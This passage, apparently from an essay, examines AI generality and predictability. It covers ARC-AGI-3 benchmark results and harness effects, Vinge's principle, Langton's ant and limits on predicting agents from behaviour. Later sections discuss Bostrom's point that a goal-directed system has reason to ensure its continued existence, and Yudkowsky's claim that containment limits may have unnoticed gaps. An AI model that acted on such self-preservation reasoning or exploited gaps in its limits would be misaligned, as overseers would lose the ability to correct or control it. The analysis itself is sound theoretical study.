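with a cap on the credit for doing better than people. A model that takes 100 actions where people took 10 therefore scores 1%. Thinking and calculating between moves are free. Later levels count for more, so that in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first two levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. One that completes all five but takes twice as many actions scores (1/2)², or 25%.

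A low score does not necessarily mean that a model learned almost nothing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, none of the four leading models it tested reached 1% on the 55 games used for testing companies' models. By November a model had scored 100% on those games.

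| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (the best of the four) | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the spring, the foundation reviewed 160 recordings of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the paint game, Opus had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two.

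The models also mistook the new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves on actions that would have made sense in those games. Completing a level could also reinforce a mistaken belief. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the level happened to be forgiving. On the second level, which required pushing shapes into matching places, Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

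GPT-5.6 Sol did better in July, scoring 7.78%, but the result still puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's researchers found two faults in the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the plans behind those moves. It also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and had long records summarised instead of cut, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

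Chollet accepted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. The foundation now reports scores from both kinds of test.

The choice of harness still mattered for GPT-6 Astra in September. With the foundation's standard harness, which let it carry forward whatever notes it wrote, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort setting. With OpenAI's harness it scored 99.9%, and 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

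But that title is too strong. Sol scored only 38.3% with its reasoning preserved, and that was on the easier public games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score under the standard harness has also risen, from 0.5% in March to 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Fewer actions than people

Astra also needed less experience than people did. In a run at the highest reasoning setting with OpenAI's harness, it scored 98.6% and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

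Before the launch, the designers expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because they thought even a model that finished a game would need far more exploration than a person. Methods that try everything still do, but ARC Prize found that the newest models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. The designers knew these games better than anyone and had just watched every leading model fail at them, so their mistake is a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on what current models cannot do.

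Astra was efficient in the number of actions it took, but it was expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra could also reason at any length between moves without lowering its score.

Astra's notes show some of what it learned. It made up a compact notation for each game and used it to record positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's location and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. Other notes listed which point on the screen controlled which part of a mechanism, or the order in which to lengthen and shorten a series of parts. Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model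 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

In a separate test, the foundation used a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. One game was a maze with guards and patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one with the rules of combat and another that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen. Together these programs amount to a readable world model, which Astra wrote during the game from its own observations. The human testers had no such tools, so these results measure the model and its tools together.

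### Where the learning took place

Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, so it learned each game in context. The foundation calls carrying lessons from one level to the next "continual learning", but all of this learning happened within a single session.

The effect of the harness supports this account. With the same weights and games, Astra scored much lower when the harness did not keep its earlier reasoning. If it had already known how to solve each game, losing that reasoning would have lowered its score less. This evidence isn't conclusive, because even a player who already knows a game needs some memory to follow a long plan.

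*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system whose learning is easier to locate. It uses a freely available model on a single computer without internet access, and nobody trained the model's weights on the test games. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files, which remain available after the earlier text has gone. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's 2026 competition. Frieder attributes the score to many separate design and training choices, which is close to what Brooks would have predicted.

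A harness can also contain knowledge about particular games. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses while they could see only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A strategy designed for certain games had helped only with similar games. Letting a model keep its own reasoning adds no knowledge of any game, yet it helped across the whole set. Argument A predicts this difference between built-in skill and learning, although the two harnesses ran with different models.

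More specialised harnesses have also produced high scores. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The harness in *Schema* (2026) has a model write a program that reproduces what it has seen in the game. With this harness, Claude Fable 5 completed all 25 public games with 57% of the actions that people needed. Results on public games are weaker evidence of learning, because the people who build a harness can study the games first.

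Models get the ability to learn within a session from training, as with the invented cipher, but evidently not all training produces it to the same degree. A model can be excellent at related tasks without having much of this ability. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a model called Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard puzzles with coloured grids, but at only 2.55% on the games.

The games are also much simpler than most of the world. They are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can often learn a rule from a single try. The robot in the last section had a door that opened on 70% of pushes. To estimate that number with a standard error of five percentage points, it would need

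0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84 pushes.

The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and the program signals when a level is complete. For these reasons, ARC Prize does not describe Astra as AGI and says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Is it only very broad training data?

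A rival explanation is that models are broad because their training data is broad. On this view, a model trained on enough games has already been trained on something similar to any new game, so what looks like learning is mostly recognition. In Chollet's terms, training would have given the model most of the solution beforehand, so a high score would be weak evidence of how efficiently it acquires skills.

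The foundation itself took a similar view in the spring, when *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models do well where they have plenty of knowledge of a subject and a procedure can check their answers exactly. The paper also explains how a company could prepare a model for a test without seeing the private questions, by having a model invent and solve similar tasks, training on the solutions that pass a check, and repeating this, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. As evidence it cites Google's Gemini 3, which correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle, although nobody had told it which numbers stood for which colours.

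The failures in the spring fit this explanation. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a model would decide it was playing Battleships or Pac-Man and could not drop the idea. The timing of the later successes is also suspicious. *Schema* notes that models whose training data end before the games were released had scored at most 30% in the basic harness. Newer models may have trained on the public games, or on many imitations of them. But they are also better at mathematics, programming and much else, so we can't tell from their dates alone why they improved.

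Other evidence is harder to explain by recognition. The 55 test games were not public, and the designers deliberately gave them rules that overlap little with those of the published ones. The best evidence comes from a much simpler system whose training data the researchers controlled. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a model trained on worlds that each had a single mechanism. With its weights frozen, it then had to predict what would happen in worlds that combined two mechanisms, in pairs that were not in its training data. It was right 31.6% of the time with no examples from the new world, and 69.3% of the time with 256 examples of actions and their results. In a related test, where the mechanisms were familiar but had new settings, it also did better than a method that looked up similar examples in the same material.

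The model reached 31.6% from training alone, and the rest of the improvement came from the examples. Both explanations are therefore partly right about this model, because it had to learn how the new world behaved but had already encountered each of the two mechanisms. Nobody has measured how much training and examples each contribute for Astra, whose training data were vastly broader.

People also rely on what they already know. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3. Both people and language models compared the games to familiar things, and both sometimes worked out a mechanism before triggering it. The paper suggests that future games contradict familiar mechanisms, for example by having objects fall upward or become lighter when stacked. If models mostly recognise what they met in training, they should lose much more of their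 efficiency in such games than people do.

The choice between the two explanations matters less for Argument A than it may seem, because the model learned its skills on either account. The explanations differ on when it learned them and how far its breadth extends. If the skills come mostly from the training data, the model is general mainly in the first sense, and it should be competent only at what the data cover. If the model learns mostly while working on a task, it can go beyond the data, as long as people let it explore and remember what it finds.

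## What can be predicted about a system

The conclusion of Argument B is that learning makes a system harder to predict, but a system can be easy to predict in one respect and hard in another. We might want to predict its next action, the final result of its actions, the range of things it can do, or the ways it will fail. Before the 1997 match, Deep Blue's designers usually couldn't name its next move, but they were confident that it would play to win and certain that it could do nothing except play chess. They discovered many of its weaknesses only by watching it play. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) recall in *Deep Blue* that they designed a number of new features after seeing specific problems in its 1996 games against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

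### Three grounds for a prediction

A prediction can rest on how a system works, on how it has behaved before, or on its goals and beliefs. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) drew a similar distinction by describing three "stances" that a person playing against a chess computer could take to predict its moves.

From the physical stance, the player uses the laws of nature to trace the electrical signals through the machine. This would work in principle but take an enormous amount of labour. From the design stance, the player assumes that every part does its job and follows the program's instructions. Typists do something similar when they expect a bell to ring near the end of a line. Both stances rely on the mechanism. From the intentional stance, the player ignores the machinery, treats the computer as having certain goals and information, and works out the most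 sensible move. We treat animals this way too. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, even if we know nothing about mouse brains.

Different stances let us predict different failures. Only the physical stance lets us predict that a computer standing in flood water won't answer, because in the design stance we assume that nothing is broken. In the intentional stance we also assume that the design is good, so we miss any blunder caused by a fault in the program. Dennett mentions that predictions from the intentional stance can also fail because the player is mistaken about the computer's goals or information, because there is no single best move, or because the player isn't good enough at chess to find the best one.

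Dennett's scheme has no separate stance for predicting from past behaviour. He comes closest when he discusses people whose actions make so little sense to others that the others can only predict them from patterns they have noticed, which he counts as a kind of design stance. It seems better to treat past behaviour separately, because one can use a record without understanding either the mechanism or the goals behind it. Somebody who didn't know the rules of chess could still have bet sensibly on Kasparov from his record. A record covers only the conditions in which the behaviour was observed, though.

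### Vinge's principle

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can't work out what a character much cleverer than the author would do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article from a website about AI safety and mathematics, makes the more general claim that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you could foresee every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves against Kasparov yourself and do as well as Deep Blue did. Its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov, so they could not have foreseen all its moves.

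The article adds that this applies to prediction "without machine aid". A reader objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get the moves that way. This is right in principle, but it would take far too long. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second, so in three minutes it examined

126,000,000 × 180 ≈ 23 billion positions.

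A person who checked one position a second, day and night, would need about 720 years to choose one move. Even then, the move might differ from the machine's, because small differences in timing among its processors affected the search, according to Campbell and colleagues.

A person can also predict many of the moves without contradicting the principle. Deep Blue's team had chosen many of its openings, and where a position has only one reasonable reply, most players can find it. But predicting a whole game is much harder. A person with a 90% chance of guessing each move, independently of the others, would have a 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, chance of guessing forty in a row. The principle doesn't apply to very simple games. Many children know the best play in noughts and crosses, so no machine can surprise them by playing it better.

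### Why the result can be easier to predict than the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict which way the car will turn at any given junction, but confidently expects to arrive at the airport. The same would be true if the friend had started from another part of the city. To predict the destination, the visitor needs to know only that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the roads.

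A comment on the essay compares this with a thermostat set to 20°C. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat responds to whatever would otherwise change it, but nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Similarly, a driver who finds a road closed takes another road to the same destination, which makes the turns harder to predict.

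A reader in a later discussion, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, objected that coin tosses are also unpredictable individually but predictable in aggregate, even though coins have no intelligence or goals. In 10,000 tosses, the share of heads will be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time.

An imaginary chess player called RandomBlue helps to answer this objection. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a game in which, on every turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but your forecast of the result differs, because you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If you know so little chess that you give each of twenty legal moves a 5% chance, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of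 them.

The two players also differ in what a surprise means. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, and you should expect the game to go worse for you. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably just drawn a bad one. With coins, the probabilities for the single tosses are all you need to work out the total. With Deep Blue you also need to know that it chooses moves because of where they lead. (Someone with unlimited time could work out where they lead and would have no need of the distinction.)

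### When confidence about the result fails

To predict whether a system will win, one needs to know that it will try to win and have some evidence of how strong it is compared with the difficulty of the task. This evidence usually comes from the system's record. Deep Blue was trying to win both in 1996, when it lost to Kasparov 4–2, and in 1997, when it beat him 3½–2½.

The confidence also fails if nobody knows the goal. A passenger who doesn't know where the driver wants to go can't work out the destination from the driver's skill. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) suggests three ways to predict what a system far more intelligent than people will do. If its designers managed to give it the goal they intended, it will pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have kept some of that person's motives. Even if its goal is unknown, people may be able to predict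 some of its intermediate aims, because a few things are useful for almost any goal. For example, a system that has a goal for the future has a reason to make sure it still exists then.

The third way allows us to predict much less than the other two. It shows what would be useful to the system, but not whether or how the system could get it. Being switched off would have stopped Deep Blue from winning, but Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, so it had no way to prevent a shutdown. We need to know a system's abilities before we can predict much of its behavior from its goals.

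In an open-ended domain, a correct prediction of the result may leave out most of what matters. A driver may get you to the airport but run several red lights on the way. Chess doesn't have this problem, because the rules define a win and any sequence of legal moves that leads to one is acceptable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who doesn't know whether a new aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but promises that it is very safe. They admit that this sounds bad, but they doubt that anyone could offer a different kind of guarantee for a general intelligence that works on unforeseen problems. The designers would have to show that the system looks for solutions that do no harm, without knowing which solution it will find, and this goal is much harder to specify than a win at chess.

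### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turned Vinge's principle into an impossibility result. He argues that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than themselves, even if they know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

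The proof has a gap, because somebody who owns a second copy of the system can run it first and read off its decisions without becoming any smarter. The proof therefore needs the same condition about machine aid as Vinge's principle. It also rules out only the prediction of every decision, so some decisions may still be predictable. For example, a superintelligence asked to multiply seven by eight will presumably answer 56.

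Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance, and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps, which he compares to predicting a physical process without following each atom. He still concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. This doesn't follow from the proof, because one can sometimes rule out a kind of harm without predicting any particular action. For example, people who couldn't predict Deep Blue's next move still knew that it would not crash a car. His conclusion is more plausible for systems with so many possible actions that nobody can check them all, but then the difficulty comes largely from the breadth of their options, and not only from their intelligence.

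He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a system is more surprising the greater the difference in intelligence between it and whoever is trying to predict it. This is reasonable for chess opponents, but it can't be true in general, because some very simple programs with no intelligence are extremely hard to predict.

### Unpredictability without learning

Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the program. People had written those programs by hand. Deep Blue was mostly hand-written too, though it had some learned parts besides the pawn values mentioned earlier. When its prepared openings ran out, it gave a bonus to moves that had done well in 700,000 grandmaster games. This counts as learned because different games would have produced different bonuses. But the bonuses mattered mainly in the opening, and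 without them the team still could not have foreseen the results of a search through billions of positions.

A much simpler example is Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Christopher Langton introduced in 1986. It has no learned parts, no goal and no opponent. The "ant" is a marker on an endless grid of white and black cells, and it repeats one rule:

- On a white cell, turn right. On a black cell, turn left.
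- Change the colour of the cell.
- Move forward one cell.

If every cell starts white, the ant turns right four times and goes round a small square back to its first cell. That cell is now black, so the ant turns left. According to *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026), the pattern has a rotational symmetry for about 500 steps. The ant then wanders erratically until around step 10,000, when it suddenly begins to repeat a cycle of 104 steps, known as the highway, that carries it away diagonally forever.

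Nothing in the rule suggests a highway, or the number 104, or a delay of 10,000 steps. The delay also depends heavily on the starting pattern. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao (2024), in *Ants on the highway*, report that with a single black cell near the ant, it mostly ranges from 1,000 to 100,000 steps. Once the highway has started on an empty part of the grid, however, prediction is easy. Each cycle moves the ant two cells sideways and two cells up or down, so after a million steps it will be about

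2 × (1,000,000 − 10,000) / 104 ≈ 19,000 cells

away in each direction.

Mathematicians can also prove that the ant never stays in a finite region, without following its path. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so its horizontal and vertical steps alternate. It also alternates between the two colours of an imaginary chessboard laid over the grid, so it enters any particular cell either always horizontally or always vertically. If the ant stayed in a finite region, there would be a finite number of possible arrangements. Because the rule can also run backwards, the ant would then have to repeat a loop, visiting each of its cells again and again. The loop would have a top cell in its rightmost column. If the ant enters that cell horizontally, it must come from the left. The cell changes colour on each visit, so the ant turns left one time and right the next, and the left turn takes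 it up and out of the loop. If it enters vertically, it must come from below, and the right turn takes it out of the loop. The ant leaves the loop in both cases, so it cannot stay in a finite region.

Nobody has proved that the highway always appears, even when only finitely many cells start black. *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, by Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, points out that if it always does, one can answer any question about such a start by running the ant until the highway begins. One would still have to run the ant to get the answer. Some infinite starting patterns are harder to predict, because they let the ant carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about where it will go.

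The evidence for the highway is therefore mostly a very long record of past behaviour. Gajardo and colleagues ran the ant from at least 100 million random starting patterns, and it reached the highway every time. They also tested related ants that use more colours, and some of the results show why even a record this long can mislead. With one four-colour rule, about 23% of the runs reached a highway within 100,000 steps. Nearly all of these reached the same highway, but about three in a million reached a different one, which a tester who stopped after a few thousand runs would probably have missed. A six-colour rule had produced no highway from a blank grid after ten billion steps. In *Sideways on the highways*, Lutfalla (2025) found two rules that lead to highways from some finite starts and to other kinds of regular behaviour from others.

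The ant and Deep Blue are nearly opposites in what one can predict about them.

| What one tries to predict | Deep Blue | Langton's ant |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Often impossible for a person | Trivial, from the colour of one cell |
| Final result | It will play for a win, and will probably beat a weaker player | The highway in every test of finite starts, but without a proof |
| Range of abilities | Chess only | Any computation, given the right infinite starting pattern |
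| Ways of failing | Breakdowns, and weaknesses that testing may reveal | None, because it has no task |

### Separating the effect of learning

These examples suggest at least five reasons why a system may be hard to predict:

- Long computation. Anyone can follow each step, but nobody knows a shortcut to the end, as with the ant.
- Superior skill. The system finds good actions that the person trying to predict it would not find, as Deep Blue did.
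- Learned content. The designers know how the system learned but not everything that it learned.
- A changing environment. The system's actions depend on outside events that nobody can foresee. Even the engineer who designed a thermostat can't say when it will turn on the heating next month.
- Chance. The system makes random choices, or accidents of timing affect what it does.

Of the five, only learned content requires learning, though a system may also have become skilful by learning. A single system can have all five, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. For instance, if AlphaZero's moves surprise people more than Deep Blue's did, this may be because AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions, or just because it plays better.

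A fairer test would use two programs of equal strength that examine the same number of positions, one with a learned evaluation and one with a hand-written one. People who had studied both programs would try to predict their moves and mistakes in unusual positions. If they did worse with the learned program, the other sources of unpredictability could not easily explain the difference. Similarly, when a language model surprises its developers, the surprise supports Argument B only if they would have been more likely to foresee the behaviour in a system whose skills they had written themselves.

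## The argument that learning makes behaviour in new settings harder to predict

Argument B starts from the premise that designers specify how a system learns but not what it will learn (B1). *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with an imaginary Mars rover. Whenever the rover crosses a patch of ground, it stores a picture and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it later sees similar ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and the code had no mistakes, because the rover acted partly on facts it had collected on Mars.

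Matthias compares such machines with expert systems, programs that apply readable rules to a problem such as finding the fault in an engine. Anyone can open an expert system, read its rules and correct a bad one. A neural network has no readable rules, because what it has learned is spread across its weights. A tester can give it inputs and watch the outputs, but can't look up what it has learned or, more importantly in Matthias's view, what it hasn't. He adds that people can't look up what someone else knows either, so they use examinations and psychological tests.

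*All Agents Created Equal?* (Lerch, 2023) describes two ways to build a self-driving car. In the classical design, engineers write the traffic rules into the car, and these rules limit what its learned parts may do. In an "end-to-end" design, one network learns the whole task of driving, for instance from recordings of a human driver. To check the written rules, engineers have to show that the rules are right and that the software applies them correctly. The end-to-end network contains no written rules, so engineers have to test how it drives. Even correct rules leave some uncertainty, because nobody can prove that a sensor will work or that a person will use the car as intended.

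### Running a frozen network in advance

A network with fixed weights is a computer program that does the same arithmetic whenever it gets the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but an operator can fix the random numbers. So anyone can find out what a network with fixed weights will do in a situation by running it on that situation. In this respect a network may be more predictable than Deep Blue, whose moves could depend on chance differences in timing.

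This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that learned systems are mysterious in principle. Its weakness is that a test run gives the answer only for an input that somebody thought to try. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 dots can take

2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶

different forms, so nobody can try them all. By contrast, a written rule such as "never open the valve when the pressure is above 10 bar" covers every possible case at once. An engineer can work out from the rule what will happen in a situation that nobody has tested. The weights also determine what happens in every case, but nobody can reason from billions of numbers in the same way.

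The contrast is weaker for written programs whose behaviour is hard to work out from their code. Langton's ant has a rule three lines long, but people still have to run it to find out when the highway will begin. A large operating system has too much code for one person to keep in mind. B1 therefore supports Argument B best when the alternative to a trained network is a written program that is easy to reason about.

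Designers can also predict something about a learned system without reading its weights. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, discuss the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which aims to guarantee that a learner will probably make few errors. In a simple textbook case, the learner chooses from a list of N possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. To be at least 1 − δ sure that this rule is wrong in no more than a fraction ε of new cases, it is enough to have

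*m* = (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)) examples.

With a million possible rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 1,700 examples. The designers can then be 95% sure that the learner will be wrong at most 1% of the time, even if they never find out which rule it chose.

The guarantee applies only if the new cases come from the same source as the examples, and in a new setting they don't. Marino and Tamburrini point out other limits. The theory assumes that something close to the correct rule is among the rules being considered, but if a robot is learning to recognise tigers from photographs, nobody can say what the correct rule is. The theory also assumes that every photograph is labelled correctly, and it doesn't limit how much damage the rare errors may do.

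Developers usually test a system on examples kept out of its training. Marino and Tamburrini warn that a good result may still mislead, because the training and test examples may both be unrepresentative of what the system will meet later. Any prediction from past behaviour has this problem, whether the system learned its skills or somebody programmed them.

### Two treatments and an untested drug

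The next premise is that a system's observed behaviour is not enough to determine what it has learned (B2). In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict from behaviour alone. They consider a system that has a world model and always takes the action that is best according to that model. The observer knows the system's goal and has complete data on what followed each decision in the original environment. The system's beliefs about the effects of its decisions there are also accurate, a condition they call "grounding". These assumptions make prediction easier than it usually is.

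Then the system moves to a new setting. Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability:

- The system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better under every world model that fits the evidence.
- It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

If there are only two options, the definitions come to the same thing, since ruling out one option leaves the other.

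The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, say tablets and injections. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The system has learned what happens to 100 typical patients on each treatment.

| Patients out of 100 | Tablets | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure, recover | 20 | 40 |
| Good blood pressure, do not recover | 20 | 0 |
| Poor blood pressure, recover | 20 | 20 |
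| Poor blood pressure, do not recover | 40 | 40 |

A system prescribes injections because sixty patients recover with them and forty with tablets. A hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose for these patients?

Forty of the 100 patients had good blood pressure anyway, so the second drug makes no difference to them. Of these, 20 recover with tablets and 40 with injections. The other 60 had poor blood pressure, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment once a drug has corrected it. They may differ from the first 40 in ways that nobody recorded, such as their general fitness. As far as the data show, all 60 might recover or none might. The possible recovery rates are therefore

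tablets: from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8,

injections: from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

The system's preference for injections is the recovery rate it expects with injections minus the rate it expects with tablets. This difference could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. A negative difference means it prefers tablets, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues also construct two complete world models that fit all the data. In one, patients on the second drug recover 80% of the time with injections and 20% with tablets. In the other, they recover 40% of the time with injections and 80% with tablets. Systems with these two models would have made the same choice in the original environment but would now make opposite choices.

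Richens and colleagues had shown that an observer can recover a general agent's world model by watching its choices. The two results are compatible, because the recovered model describes how the environment has worked so far. In the medical example, the observer already knows this exactly, and the uncertainty is about a change that the data do not cover.

### Knowledge that narrows the range

The range depends on how often the new condition already occurred in the original environment. If *d* is the difference between the treatments that the observer can already see among patients with good blood pressure, as a share of all patients, and *u* is the share of patients with poor blood pressure, the range runs from

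*d* − *u* to *d* + *u*.

Here *d* = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and *u* = 0.6. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients had good blood pressure, and that 60 of these recovered with injections but 30 with tablets. Then *d* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.1, and the range is 0.2 to 0.4, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose injections.

Knowledge of causes can help even more. Suppose the system knows that no hidden factor, such as fitness, affects both blood pressure and recovery. The 60 untested patients should then respond like the other 40, all of whom recovered with injections and half with tablets. The preference would be exactly 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Bellot and colleagues analyse a weaker assumption, that accounting for some measured factor removes any such hidden influence, and show that it also narrows the range. Data from other environments can narrow it too, such as observations of the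 system in a trial where the experimenters controlled some patients' blood pressure.

Less favourable assumptions widen the range.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest preference for injections | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The system's beliefs are accurate and its goal is known | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Its beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| It pursues its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure shows health | −0.64 | 0.82 |
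| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows what | −1 | 1 |

The second row measures the error by a standard distance between probability distributions, and Bellot and colleagues estimated its limits by random sampling. The last row holds regardless of what the system did before. If we know only that something about blood pressure will change, past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Some information about the new patients, such as how many have high or low blood pressure, can narrow the range again.

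The theorem does not depend on learning, so the range would be the same for a hand-written program if the observer could see only its behaviour. But people can usually open a hand-written program and look for the part that deals with blood pressure. B2 therefore depends on how hard it is to read a trained network, and it will matter less if researchers get better at tracing what networks compute.

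The range also includes every world model that fits the data, however strange, without showing which are likely. Real learners have priors, and if a certain kind of network nearly always learns a world model in which new patients respond like old ones, an observer who knows this can predict much more than the theorem allows. Bellot and colleagues mention the lack of probabilities as a possible limitation. They also leave out asking a language model what it would do, and caution that its answer might not match its actions.

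### Options that nobody listed

The medical system had only two options, both known beforehand. According to B3, a general learner meets settings, and has options, that nobody listed in advance. There can be too many combinations to list in full, but an observer can ignore those that obviously achieve nothing.

Behaviour is harder to predict when the observer doesn't recognise an option's value. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense for a beginner, but only on the board, so the beginner can still be confident that the program won't knock the board over.

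According to Vinge's principle, an agent can be uncontainable because it is smarter than the observer. Yudkowsky adds that a less capable agent may also be uncontainable if it searches possibilities that people find hard to think about. He suggests this explains many of the stories about AI programs that found surprising solutions.

He also describes a stronger form, in which the agent knows facts that the observer doesn't. A person in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might have understood the idea of running cold river water over the surfaces. But that person could not have predicted an air conditioner, and would not have recognised a drawing of one as a solution without a demonstration or an explanation.

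One objection to B3 is that it concerns breadth of options and has little to do with learning, since a hand-written program with access to the internet and a bank account would also have a huge number of options. The objection holds for the weaker form. The stronger form is more closely connected to learning, because a system that learns can find facts that none of its designers knew, while a program that contains only facts its designers wrote down can't begin with such a fact.

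Another objection is that people can limit what a system is able to do. If the harness only lets a model answer questions about train times, the model's knowledge of chemistry gives it few extra ways to act. Yudkowsky warns that every computer is part of the real world, so a limit may have gaps that its designers haven't noticed. Limits also make a general system less useful, because people want it partly to find methods they wouldn't have thought of and so can't list beforehand.

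### Beetles, bottles and a digger wasp

Animals with built-in responses also meet things their ancestors never met. If Argument B is right, their behaviour should be easier to predict than that of animals that learn more.

KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) describes how the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle trying to mate with a brown beer bottle beside a road in Western Australia. They put four such bottles on open ground, and within 30 minutes two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists moved them. Another beetle elsewhere held on to its bottle even while ants were biting it. Females of this species are large, golden brown and covered in small dimples, and the bottles were also large and golden brown, with small bumps near the base.

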